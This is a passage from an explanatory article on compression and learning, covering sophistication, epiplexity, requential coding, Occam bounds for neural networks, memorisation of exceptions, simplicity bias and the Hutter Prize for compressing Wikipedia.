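where c is a small allowance, or slack, above the shortest description. A string of 10,000 zeros has a sophistication near zero, and so does a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, although the tosses take about 10,000 bits to describe. At the other extreme, *Meaningful Information* proves that some strings contain almost no accidental information, so that nearly all their bits belong to the model. Chaitin's theorem prevents anyone from proving that a particular string is highly sophisticated.

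One could instead blur the data and measure the complexity of what remains, but someone would have to choose how to blur them. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) lists as an advantage of sophistication that its definition already specifies the blurring, which is to replace the string with its set.

Someone still has to choose the slack, and the choice can change the answer completely. In the coin example, the set of all sequences gives a total 811 bits above the minimum. With a slack of 900 bits, that set would be good enough, and the sophistication would drop from 13 bits to almost nothing. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes strings for which the choice matters more. Suppose a 10,000-bit string has a shortest program of 9,000 bits, and only the set containing just that string comes close to this minimum. With a slack below 1,000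 bits, its sophistication is 9,000 bits. Its coarse sophistication, a variant that allows any slack but adds it to the model length, is 1,000 bits.

### Short programs that take too long

Sophistication also ignores running time, and a regularity can be useless in practice if it takes too long to compute. Semenov and colleagues prove that for any computable time limit t(n), there is a string of n bits that no program shorter than n bits can print within the limit, because there are fewer such programs than n-bit strings. A slow program can run all of these programs for t(n) steps each and then print the first n-bit string that none of them produced. It needs only n and some fixed instructions, or about log2 n bits plus a constant. A receiver with unlimited time can store the string as this short program, but one limited to t(n) steps has to store all n bits.

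Leonard Adleman gave a more concrete example in 1979, the largest prime factor of 2^136 + 1. This short phrase describes the number completely, but finding its digits requires factoring a 41-digit number.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* puts a time limit into the two-part formula. It considers programs that can compute the probability of any given data, and draw samples, within T steps. Let P\* be the program that minimises

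|P| + E[−log2 P(X)],

where X is data from some random source and E denotes the average over that source. The length of P\* is the epiplexity of the source, S_T(X), and the average residual under P\* is its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what remains unpredictable to it. For fair coin tosses, epiplexity is a small constant and time-bounded entropy is one bit per toss.

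A pseudorandom generator shows how these quantities differ from the older ones. It expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has 256 bits, the generator's program has 5,000 and the output has a million. The program and seed together describe the output exactly in about 5,256 bits, and the program prints it quickly. Someone who has only the output would have to search up to 2^256 seeds to find that description.

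A probability model runs into the same problem. The true distribution gives each possible output a probability of about 2^−256 and every other sequence zero. To compute these probabilities, a model has to decide whether a given sequence is an output at all, and an efficient program that could do this would break the generator. An efficient model can therefore do little better than to treat the output as coin tosses. If k is the seed length, n the output length and ε the tiny advantage that an efficient test may have, the paper proves that

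H_Poly ≥ n − 2 − nε and S_Poly ≤ c + nε,

where "Poly" stands for running times that grow no faster than a power of the length, and c is a constant. For the million-bit output, time-bounded entropy is about a million bits and epiplexity is close to a constant, while Shannon's entropy is only 256 bits.

The theorem applies only when the seed is unknown. If the source always emitted the same sequence, a model could contain the seed and still count as short and fast, because the definition limits how long a model may run but not how long it takes to find. The paper mentions a stricter definition that admits only models a given training procedure can reach.

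Limited computing power can also make a longer, imperfect model the better choice when a short exact one exists. The paper shows this with cellular automata, rows of binary cells in which each new cell depends on three old ones. All the rules are equally short, but language models trained to predict the row 48 steps later learned very different amounts. They soon predicted rule 15 almost perfectly. They made no progress with rule 30, so the later row was almost entirely time-bounded entropy. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide, and the models kept improving as they learned these patterns.

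In a further experiment with rule 54, one network predicted the final row directly and another worked through the intermediate rows. Up to a certain computing budget, the direct network gave the shorter total description length, and its estimated model length grew as it learned more about the patterns. Above that budget, the step-by-step network gave the shorter total, probably because it had learned the simple rule, and both the total and the model length fell abruptly.

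### Estimates for text and images

Nobody can search every program that runs within a time limit, so the paper restricts the search to neural networks. For each computing budget, it varies the network size and the amount of training data and keeps the combination with the shortest total description length. The average loss on new data gives the time-bounded entropy. The regret of a prequential code gives a rough estimate of epiplexity.

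Requential coding gives a stricter estimate because it transmits the network without transmitting the training data:

1. A teacher network, trained on real data, generates artificial text for a student network to learn from.
2. Any typical sample from the teacher would do, so the sender doesn't have to specify a particular one. A method called relative entropy coding uses this freedom to send a sample in about KL(teacher‖student) bits.
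3. The receiver decodes the sample and trains an identical copy of the student on it.

Requential coding gives an explicit code for the student, whose length is the sum of the divergences between the teacher's and student's predictions, plus a small overhead. Once the student predicts as well as the teacher, further samples add almost no bits, however random the text is. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger, although the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order. Requential coding is 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding.

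The paper compared web text, chess games and small images, using a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters. Epiplexity was only a tiny part of the total information in all three. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most total information, but more than 99% of it, such as exact pixel values, was random to these networks.

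The paper also extrapolated to a trillion tokens and 10^25 operations, using published formulas for how loss falls with scale. Text again had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. But these estimates use the rougher prequential method and depend on how the data is encoded. Converting images into visual tokens raised their epiplexity considerably, probably because the networks could then concentrate on larger structures.

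High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task. After fine-tuning, the chess models trained with the final position first, which had the higher epiplexity, were better at judging who was ahead than those trained on the other order, but the two did equally well on chess puzzles.

### Should a code have to be lossless?

The figures for images support a common objection to lossless compression as a goal for intelligent systems. A lossless code has to reproduce every pixel of a photograph, while people remember what it shows and forget the pixels. Suppose a photograph of a printed page has 10 million pixels with 3 bits of camera noise each, and the page contains 2,000 characters, or about 2,000 bits of text. A better model of the camera that reduces the bits used for noise by 1% would save 300,000 bits, while knowing the entire text in advance would save about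 2,000.

Hutter answers this objection in the FAQ of the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, partly by arguing that all contestants face the same noise, so it adds the same number of bits to every entry. This is correct for true randomness, such as the coin tosses above. It doesn't apply to the photograph, where the better camera model wins because some of the apparent noise was predictable.

Hutter answers the objection more directly through his choice of data. He writes that spelling and grammatical errors are very rare in the contest's Wikipedia text. He left out photographs, audio and video partly because compressing them would mostly mean modelling physics rather than cognition. These choices protect his contest from the objection but concede it for camera data. About a quarter of the text file is tables, links and markup, which he counts as human knowledge because people produced them.

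Hutter also points out that many modern neural networks fit their training data almost perfectly and are in that sense lossless. The comparison with lossless compression is weak, because these networks are usually trained without counting the bits needed to describe their weights.

A good argument for lossless compression is that nobody knows beforehand which details are noise. If the code keeps every detail, researchers can later reconsider which ones matter. Some apparent noise will turn out to follow a rule, such as typing errors that depend on a country's keyboards. A lossy compression contest would also need a judge to decide which details an entry may drop, while a lossless entry can be checked by comparing two files.

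The number of bits does not measure importance. If a tumour is equally likely to be benign or malignant, recording the diagnosis takes one bit, the same as recording a coin toss.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a setting where a chatbot user wants a correct solution to a problem and its exact wording doesn't matter. In the paper's protocol, the small language model Haiku attempts a problem, then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The larger model Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. If the receiver can run an identical copy of Haiku, the sender only has to transmit the ten answers. That is 0.06% to 0.4% of the bits in a full response from Opus, counted at about 17 bits per token.

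On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, the revised solution was correct 23–72% of the time on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from a set of only 12 problems. As a control, Haiku answered its own questions, which transmits nothing.

| Benchmark | Solved after Haiku's own answers | Solved after Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1% | 23.3% |
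| MATH, algebra | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.5% | 7.9% |

So most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, so the protocol may do worse on problems without an answer key.

A simpler experiment gives a better idea of how many bits go into wording. Opus rewrote its AIME solutions as briefly as it could, and another language model was used to compress both versions. The short versions were about a quarter as long but took about half as many bits. Stock phrases such as "Step 1:" are easy to predict, so removing them saves fewer bits than their length suggests.

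All these tests used problems with checkable answers. The paper includes no tests on advice or creative writing, where the question of who decides what a code may drop would come up again.

### Rules with exceptions

Hutter's point that one can't always tell noise from useful data also applies to learning. A training label that contradicts a learner's rule may be a mistake or a fact worth remembering. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study this with a simple mathematical model in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. Each input is a list of d random numbers. Most labels follow a rule, which is + if a certain weighted sum of the numbers is positive and − otherwise. The remaining share ε of the labels are "facts", each decided by a fair coin flip. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts.

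With ε = 0.2, a fifth of the labels are random facts. Half of these agree with the rule by chance, so 10% of all labels contradict it. A learner that knows the rule exactly still needs H(0.1) = 0.47 bits per label to store the exceptions, and no model can reduce this on average. The training data would look the same if 10% of the labels were errors. Farné and colleagues change only the test, in which the learner must apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels from training.

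A linear classifier can't both apply the rule and recall the facts well. It has only d adjustable weights, and if they match the rule, they give the wrong answer for about half the facts. Kernel regression, which bases each prediction on the input's similarity to all the training examples, has enough capacity for both. With almost no regularisation, it recalls every fact and can still apply the rule to new inputs.

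How well it does so depends on the kernel, the function that measures similarity. In this model, all that matters about the kernel is the balance between its linear part, which learns the rule, and its nonlinear part, which can store facts. Under the squared-error loss, one balance gives both perfect recall and the lowest error on new inputs that any of these kernels can reach. For ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, this error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. With a stronger linear part, the learner has to forget some facts to reach the lowest error, and with a weaker one, it recalls everything but learns the rule less well.

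With more data, the kernel falls further behind the best possible learner in relative terms. Once there is enough data, quadrupling the number of examples halves the kernel's error but cuts the best possible error to a quarter. No choice of kernel or regularisation improves the kernel's rate under the squared-error loss, so forgetting the facts would not make it learn at a faster rate. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can both learn at the faster rate and recall the facts.

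They then tested trained networks on photographs. The rule was to distinguish cats from dogs. Of the 6,144 training images, 1,228 were pictures of cars with random labels, which served as the facts. After training a network, they froze all but its final layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. A four-layer network still gave every car its assigned label at the setting with the lowest error on new cats and dogs. A two-layer network could reach its lowest error only by recalling fewer of the car labels. The task may be easier than the mathematical version because cars look different from cats and dogs, while the random inputs in the mathematical version don't indicate which labels are facts.

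Facts in this model don't help predict new cases, but real exceptions often resemble each other. "Sing" becomes "sang" and "ring" becomes "rang", so remembering one helps with the other. Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel tested the common practice of discarding unusual examples in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* (1998). Their main method stored all the training examples and gave a new case the label of the most similar one. They removed 1% to 50% of the examples, choosing either those least typical of their label or the worst predictors of their neighbours' labels.

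Discarding exceptions never clearly improved accuracy and usually reduced it. For pronouncing written words, removing even 1% of the examples significantly reduced accuracy. For finding noun phrases, however, removing up to 30% of the examples, starting with those that predicted their neighbours worst, did no significant harm. Removing the most typical examples eventually reduced accuracy too, though usually by less, so part of the damage came from having less data.

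Daelemans and colleagues also compared the full memory with C5.0, a program that builds decision trees and prunes branches that rest on few examples.

| Task | Full memory | C5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouncing written words | 93.45% | 92.48% |
| Tagging parts of speech | 97.94% | 97.97% |
| Attaching prepositional phrases | 83.48% | 80.89% |

C5.0 was slightly but significantly better at tagging parts of speech. Pruning explains most of why it did worse at pronunciation, where a tree with almost no pruning reached 93.34%. Turning off pruning made no significant difference for prepositional phrases. Daelemans and colleagues attribute the remaining disadvantage to the structure of a tree, which at each branch cuts off examples that may be similar in other respects.

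In the pronunciation data, 36% of the examples had a nearest neighbour with a different label, and 60% belonged to clusters with at most five neighbours that shared their label. Such a cluster is a regularity that covers few examples. MDL adds a rule for it only when the rule saves more bits than it takes to state. The full memory can use a cluster from its first example, but it also keeps every mistake. The least typical examples included loanwords such as "Czech" in the pronunciation data and annotation errors in the part-of-speech data. Neither way of selecting exceptions could reliably remove the errors without also removing useful examples.

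## What code length says about generalisation in neural networks

Daelemans and colleagues had to test each language task to find out whether stored exceptions helped with new cases, but code length allows a more general prediction. If a model has a short enough code, its error rates on new data and training data are probably close. This holds only if the new data come from the same source as the training data, and it helps with neural networks only if someone can find short codes for them.

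### The Occam bound

The Occam bound is the simplest form of this guarantee. Suppose n training examples come independently from one source, and a learner picks a classifier that fits them.

1. Take a single classifier that someone chose before seeing the examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its error rate on new data exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
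2. A learner chooses after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to hold for every candidate at once. Fix a prefix code for classifiers beforehand, and allow a classifier with an L-bit codeword a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L). By the Kraft inequality, the shares 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so the chance of a failure anywhere is at most δ.
3. Set e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solve for t.

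With probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is therefore at most

√( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for other losses, multiplied by the largest value the loss can take. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.06 for a classifier of 1,000 bits and at most 0.17 for one of 8,000 bits. At about 288,500 bits the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits the gap.

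The code may depend on anything except the training examples, because step 2 fails for a code that someone designs after seeing them.

Model bits and residual bits count equally towards the description length but enter the bound differently. Suppose a 2,000-bit classifier gets 1% of 100,000 training labels wrong, with no pattern in the errors. Moving the 8,070 bits of corrections into the classifier reduces the training error to zero and leaves the description length unchanged. The error rate on new data does not change either, because the corrections apply only to training examples.

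| Classifier | Model length (bits) | Training error | Limit on new error, Hoeffding | Limit on new error, Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect | 2,000 | 1% | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Imperfect, corrections moved inside | 10,070 | 0% | 18.7% | 6.7% |
| Exact | 5,000 | 0% | 13.2% | 3.4% |

Storing the model's mistakes lowers its training error by one percentage point, but it weakens the evidence for the model's predictions because the upper limit on its error rate on new data rises by more than nine points.

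The last column uses Chernoff's inequality, which reflects that error rates near zero vary less from sample to sample than rates near one half. The exact classifier looks worse than the imperfect one under the Hoeffding bound, even though its total description is half as long, but slightly better under the Chernoff bound. A ranking by such bounds therefore depends partly on how tight the inequality is.

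PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds extend the argument to learners that produce a distribution Q over models instead of one model. They use a prior distribution P, chosen before the data is seen, and replace the code length with the divergence KL(Q‖P), apart from small terms. The bounds apply to the average error of models drawn from Q. The differentiable code length for transformers contains a divergence of the same kind.

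### Why the number of weights overstates what a network has learned

Current methods need about 4 bits per weight to avoid losing much accuracy. At that rate, any network with more than about 72,000 weights exceeds 288,500 bits, the length at which the bound for 100,000 examples becomes useless. Networks with far more weights often predict well, so either their performance has nothing to do with short codes or they can be described in far fewer than 4 bits per weight.

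Qiu and colleagues give a reason to think that counting the bits in a network's rounded weights overestimates its description length. A network with billions of randomly initialised weights, trained on a handful of examples, has a very short description, because the random seed, the training program and the examples are enough to reproduce it. But its final weights look like billions of unrelated numbers, and storing them takes at least one bit each, even after rounding. The size of the rounded file therefore depends mainly on the size of the network, however little the network has learned.

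Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, measures how precisely a sender has to state the weights. Suppose any setting will do if its predictions cost at most ε extra per example. If the acceptable settings fill a volume V(ε) out of a total volume W, picking out that region takes about log2(W/V(ε)) bits. For small ε the volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. With n examples, a tolerance proportional to 1/n is precise enough, because the extra cost over the whole data set then stays bounded. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* proves that a two-part code exists whose excess over the true distribution's code length is

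λ log2 n,

minus a much smaller term and up to a constant. The proof assumes independent data and a network that can represent the true distribution.

In a model with two weights that both matter, the acceptable region is an ellipse whose area shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ is 1. If only one weight matters, the region is a strip whose width shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ is 1/2. A still flatter region can have λ = 1/4. With a million examples, stating the weights takes about 20, 10 and 5 bits in these three cases, ignoring constants. In ordinary statistical models with k parameters, λ equals k/2, which gives the earlier formula (k/2) log2 n, but in neural networks λ can be much smaller than k/2.

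Watanabe also showed that, for a Bayesian learner, the leading term of the error on new data is λ/n, so a small λ means both a short code and a small error. The theorem doesn't cover gradient descent, which is how most networks are trained.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares estimates of λ with how coarsely one can round the weights of Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters. The experimenters estimated λ by randomly disturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rose. For each stage of training, they also found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding. The relation was linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98), though the fit leaves out some stages. Both the estimated λ and the fineness of rounding needed rose as training went on.

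The estimates depend on settings the experimenter chooses, and nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two measures capture something in common than that either gives the right number of bits. It also doesn't test how well the models predict new text.

### Requential coding

Requential coding, in which a student network trains on artificial data from a teacher, gives an actual upper limit on a network's code length. The message stays short because the student itself proposes the data, so the sender only has to record which proposals the teacher selects:

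1. Sender and receiver start with identical students and a shared random seed. With the seed, both can generate the same numbered list of batches of text from the student's own probabilities.
2. The sender goes down the list and accepts or rejects each batch at random, favouring those that the teacher considers more probable than the student does. With the right acceptance rule, the accepted batch is a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
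3. The sender transmits the number of the accepted batch.
4. The receiver generates that batch, and both train their students on it.

The receiver never needs the teacher. With an efficient acceptance rule, the number takes at most

KL + 2 log2(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits

on average, where KL is the divergence of the student from the teacher over the whole batch.

Suppose each batch is 1,000 coin tosses, and the student gives heads a probability of 1/2 while the teacher gives it 3/4. Sending one particular batch with the student's probabilities takes 1,000 bits, but if any typical batch from the teacher will do, sending one takes at most 209 bits, of which 189 are the divergence. Once the student has learned the probability 3/4, the divergence is zero and sending a typical batch takes about five bits. Even a perfect prequential code would still need 811 bits for the tosses, because it has to send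 a particular batch.

To encode that first batch, the sender would have to search about 2^189 proposals, which no computer could do. To measure the code length without this search, Qiu and colleagues draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. This is enough for a generalisation bound, which requires only that the code exist. They also prove that the actual message length stays close to the reported sum. In a run with 100 million parameters, they estimate the deviation at less than 1%.

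The result depends on the teacher, which should be better than the student but not too different from it. Qiu and colleagues average the teacher's recent weights to remove fluctuations that would otherwise lengthen the student's code. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data until its loss returns to its previous level. The new teacher usually differs less from the student than the old one did. Better teachers might shorten the code further.

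Researchers compared codes for transformers with 100 million parameters trained on web text, on text split into single characters, and on small images. Such a network takes 3.2 billion bits to store at 32 bits per parameter and 400 million at 4 bits. On all three kinds of data, the prequential code was longer than the 32-bit version, because it also contains the exact training data. The requential code was shorter than the 4-bit version on all three, and roughly 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the prequential code. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that uses computing power most efficiently, the requential code came to about 1 bit per parameter.

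Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks had shorter codes at the same level of performance. They trained networks of up to a billion parameters and measured the code length of each when it matched the final loss of the smallest. This length fell as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, because larger networks needed less information from the teacher to reach that loss. Groups of up to eight networks that averaged their predictions showed the same effect.

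This doesn't prove that the larger networks are simpler in Kolmogorov's sense. Decoding with a larger student also uses more computing power, and Qiu and colleagues think that a larger network could help encode a small one in fewer bits. A code length measured this way is an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, and it may be much closer to the true value for some networks than for others.

The code also describes the student, not the teacher. Applying it to an existing network requires training a student to imitate that network, and any guarantee then covers the student.

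### Guarantees for language models

The Occam bound doesn't apply directly to language models, because tokens in a text depend on each other and the loss on a single token has no upper limit. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) deals with both problems. It uses an inequality for dependent sequences and mixes the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, so that no token gets a probability near zero. In natural-log units, the gap per token is at most

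C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

where V is the number of different tokens, Σ reflects how much the loss varies, and C is roughly L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens.

For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the code length per parameter determines C. At 4 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the bound allows a gap of 2.9 bits per token even without the Σ term. Encoding the same network at 1 bit per parameter reduces the allowed gap to 0.9 bits per token, which can make a nearly useless guarantee informative.

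The best earlier bounds for such models came from rounding the weights to 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues compared their requential bound with a generous version of that method, in which rounding does not worsen the predictions. The requential bound was tighter, and it improved as models grew. For character-level text, it limited the gap of a 247-million-parameter model to 0.38 bits per character. The tests on web text used models with up to a billion parameters.

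The improvement occurs because the code grows more slowly than the network. Among the five largest models in each series, bits per parameter fell along a power law. If the trend continued, the guaranteed gap would shrink towards zero, but this extrapolates from measurements and the theorem doesn't imply it.

With the training text fixed at two billion characters, the bound on expected loss also fell, from 2.18 to 1.99 bits per character, as models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Larger models fitted the text better, and the extra bits needed to describe them didn't cancel the gain. Rounding each parameter to four bits can't show this improvement, because every added parameter then adds 4 bits to the code.

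These guarantees are narrower than the usual meaning of "generalise". The theorem bounds the average loss expected if each training token were redrawn, given the actual text before it. Predicting the loss on a new document from the same source goes beyond this result, and predicting it on a document from a different source goes much further.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the code grew so fast that the bound was best after about one pass. They interpret this as predicting gradual overfitting. But a weaker bound allows overfitting without showing that it happens. Part of the weakening also comes from the method, because the code can only grow during training, even if the network forgets what it learned earlier. The extra bits may therefore overstate how much the network has memorised.

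### Regret and the generalisation gap

Regret, the extra bits a learner uses while learning, is easier to measure than a requential code. It is not a code for the weights, but Yang and colleagues connect it to one. If the labels for the same training inputs were collected again many times, and a network trained each time, some final weights would come up more often than others. Weights that come up with probability T get a codeword of −log2 T bits. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a real network, but Yang and colleagues prove that if training is deterministic, the average regret is at least the average codeword length. If training involves chance, the regret is an upper limit on the information that the weights contain about the labels.

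The proof requires "interpolation-genericity", which means that the trained network must give the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could knowing only the inputs, the training procedure and the final weights. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold if the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that its weights reveal the labels.

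The second part of that expectation is doubtful for real networks, since changing one label will usually change some digit of the final weights. But with fixed inputs and deterministic training, the labels determine the weights, so the weights can't contain more information than the labels. The prequential code can't be shorter on average than the information in the labels. The average length of the weights can therefore exceed the average regret by at most the average residual length under the final networks, which is close to zero if they fit their labels almost perfectly.

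Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test errors, but it is too weak to exclude anything. It applies to a fixed pool of examples split at random into a training set and a test set, and the model's description has to include the split. If a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong, the chance that a random split would put all its errors in the test set is one in the number of possible splits. The bound excludes only outcomes less likely than that, so it allows this one even if the regret is zero.

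The case for regret as a predictor of generalisation therefore rests on experiments. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on samples of 15,000 images from CIFAR-10, varying depth, weight decay, batch size, random seed and sample. Among networks that classified more than 85% of their training images correctly, regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalisation gap, measured in either loss or classification errors. An estimate of the information in the weights correlated at only 0.25 and 0.08 respectively. For the 99 CIFAR-100 networks, regret's correlations with the gap were also at least 0.9. The theorem's condition fails for the three underfitted networks with negative regret.

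Some of this correlation is built into the definitions. Rearranging the formula for excess description length gives

regret / n = generalisation gap + excess description length / n.

The gap in loss is one of the two parts of the regret per example. Regret can still be useful if no test set is available. But the correlation doesn't show that small regret causes good generalisation, or that lowering regret by other means, such as a higher learning rate, would improve generalisation.

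### Whether training favours short descriptions

Ordinary training minimises the residual length but not the model length. If it still tends to find networks with short codes, that tendency must come from the architecture, the starting weights or how gradient descent updates the weights.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks use the features that give the shortest two-part code. The task was to classify a handwritten digit as smaller or greater than five. Besides the digit's shape, each image had a colour that partly predicted the answer and a small watermark from a set of patterns. Colour is easy to learn, digit shape is harder, and the watermarks require memorising each pattern.

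For each feature they estimated a model length and a residual length per image, then calculated the break-even data set size, above which the more complex feature gives the shorter total. They trained ordinary networks on data sets of different sizes and recorded the size at which the networks began to rely more on the complex feature than on the simpler one. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. As the break-even formula implies, the networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and switched from shape to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns. The networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal code switches at a single size.

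This is good evidence that the trade-off predicts what networks learn, but it is weaker evidence for claims about short descriptions in general. Marty and colleagues estimated a feature's model length by the regret of a network that learns only that feature. By this measure, a feature is complex if networks need many examples to learn it, so it is less surprising that they also need many examples before they use it.

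The experiment also shows why the Occam bound applies only to similar data. With few images, the shortest description used colour, which would fail on new images with different colours. With enough images, networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks, which would fail on images with different watermarks. In both cases, the feature that gave the shortest total description worked well on images from the same source. In the second case, a network trained on fewer images would have worked better on images from a different source.

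Gradient descent can also settle on descriptions much longer than necessary, as it did in the parity task, or move away from exact networks, as it did in the formal-language tests. Shaw and colleagues add that attempts to use description length as a training penalty have not yet reliably improved generalisation.

These results are compatible with the success of requential coding. A network may have a code much shorter than its weights suggest, even if a far shorter solution exists but cannot be found. Training can favour some compressible networks over others without minimising description length.

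### Does a short code explain good predictions?

Older theories explained generalisation by the capacity of a class of models, meaning how well its members can fit arbitrary labels. A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues cast doubt on this. They trained standard image classifiers on random labels, and the networks fitted them almost perfectly. The same architectures predicted well when trained on the real labels, even without the usual regularisation penalties. Capacity was the same in both cases, so it can't explain why only the networks trained on real labels generalised.

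Code length can at least distinguish a network that fits random labels from one that fits real labels. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces them all almost certainly has a code about that long, even for someone who already has the images. At that length the Occam bound exceeds 1. A network trained on real labels can have a much shorter code, because the images largely determine the labels.

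In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) doubt an explanation held by several researchers, that networks generalise because training is biased towards simple models among all those that fit the data. They argue that the classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class of models, while this explanation relies on the simplicity of individual models. An individual model's simplicity depends on the choice of code, and they know of no comparable theorem that connects it to generalisation.

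The derivation of the Occam bound supports much of this objection. It requires only that the code satisfy the Kraft inequality and be chosen before seeing the data. The bound would still hold if the shortest codewords were assigned to the most convoluted classifiers. It works because there are few short codewords, so a classifier with one of them is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. The proof does not imply that any classifier with a short codeword will fit the sample.

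Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that PAC-Bayes bounds based on compression apply to individual models and can be informative, but point out that the bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. Still, if someone fixes a code, then trains a network and finds that it has a short codeword and a low training error, the bound holds whether or not the world is simple. The bound doesn't explain why such networks exist for real data or why training finds them.

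A long code doesn't prove that a network generalises poorly. It may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one, as with the transformers whose prequential codes were longer than their weights. The network may also have stored noise alongside a good rule. Suppose 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random and a network fits them all. Storing the errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, so the Occam bound can't guarantee a gap between training and test error below 40%, however large the data set. Yet the network could be wrong on little more than 10% of new labels, and no predictor can expect to do better than 10% if those labels are equally noisy.

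Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis that splits the learned function into a smooth part that predicts well and a "spiky" part that fits the noise without much effect elsewhere. This resembles a short rule with a table of corrections. If one could separate the parts and show that the spikes rarely affect new cases, the bound for the smooth part would explain the network's success. A bound based on the length of the whole network can't explain it, because that length includes both parts.

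Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify a preference for simple models. They find the claim that the world is simple too broad to explain much. A more modest possibility is that people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. The assumption of simplicity may also hold for only some tasks.

Some evidence supports this last view. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes experiments that adapted a network's activation functions to individual data sets instead of using the standard rectifier, which earlier work had linked to the bias towards simple functions. On some tasks, the rectifier's bias was not the best one.

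## Compression as a measure of intelligence

A short code is some evidence that a model will predict well on similar data. Marcus Hutter goes further, claiming that how small a program can compress human knowledge measures its intelligence. A program can shorten a text only by finding regularities in it, and many regularities in an encyclopedia are facts about the world.

The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* FAQ shows how understanding a text helps to compress it, using a passage about web documents from which Hutter removed twelve words. One missing word is "two", which comes before "types" in a sentence that goes on to list a numeric reference and a character entity reference. A program that can count the items gives "two" a high probability and so encodes it in very few bits, while a program that only matches strings of letters needs more.

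### The Hutter Prize

Hutter has run a contest on this basis, the Hutter Prize, since 2006. Since 2020, the file to compress has been enwik9, the first 10^9 bytes of a Wikipedia snapshot. An entrant submits a compressor that reads enwik9 and outputs a second program, which must reproduce the file exactly without any input. The score is the combined size of the two programs.

The second program contains both the compressed text and the instructions for decompressing it. Storing phrases in the instructions therefore gains nothing, because they take up as much space there as in the compressed text. Entrants could still try to shorten the instructions, but typical decompressors are smaller than 100 KB. Even removing one entirely would improve the current record by less than 0.1%, and a prize requires a 1% improvement.

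Counting the compressor's size closes another loophole. If it didn't count, someone could prepare the compressed file by hand or on a supercomputer, put it inside the compressor and have the compressor print it without reading enwik9. Under the rules, this would roughly double the score. Entrants may also submit the decompressor and the compressed file separately, but the decompressor then counts twice, unless it is also the compressor. Otherwise they could put the whole text in the decompressor and submit a trivial compressor that outputs an empty file.

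Each program may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, but no graphics processor. It must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the machine's score on a standard speed test. The limit is about 49 hours on one core of the contest's laptop. Hutter wants to reward new algorithms rather than expensive hardware. With unlimited computing power, an entrant could try every possible program.

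As of April 2026, the record on the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page was 110,793,128 bytes, which is 11.1% of the original size, or 0.886 bits per character. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 with the program fx2-cmix. They improved on the previous record by 1.59% and received the same percentage of €500,000, or €7,950. Their result was 5% smaller than the 2019 baseline, which fits Hutter's expectation of at most about 1% improvement a year.

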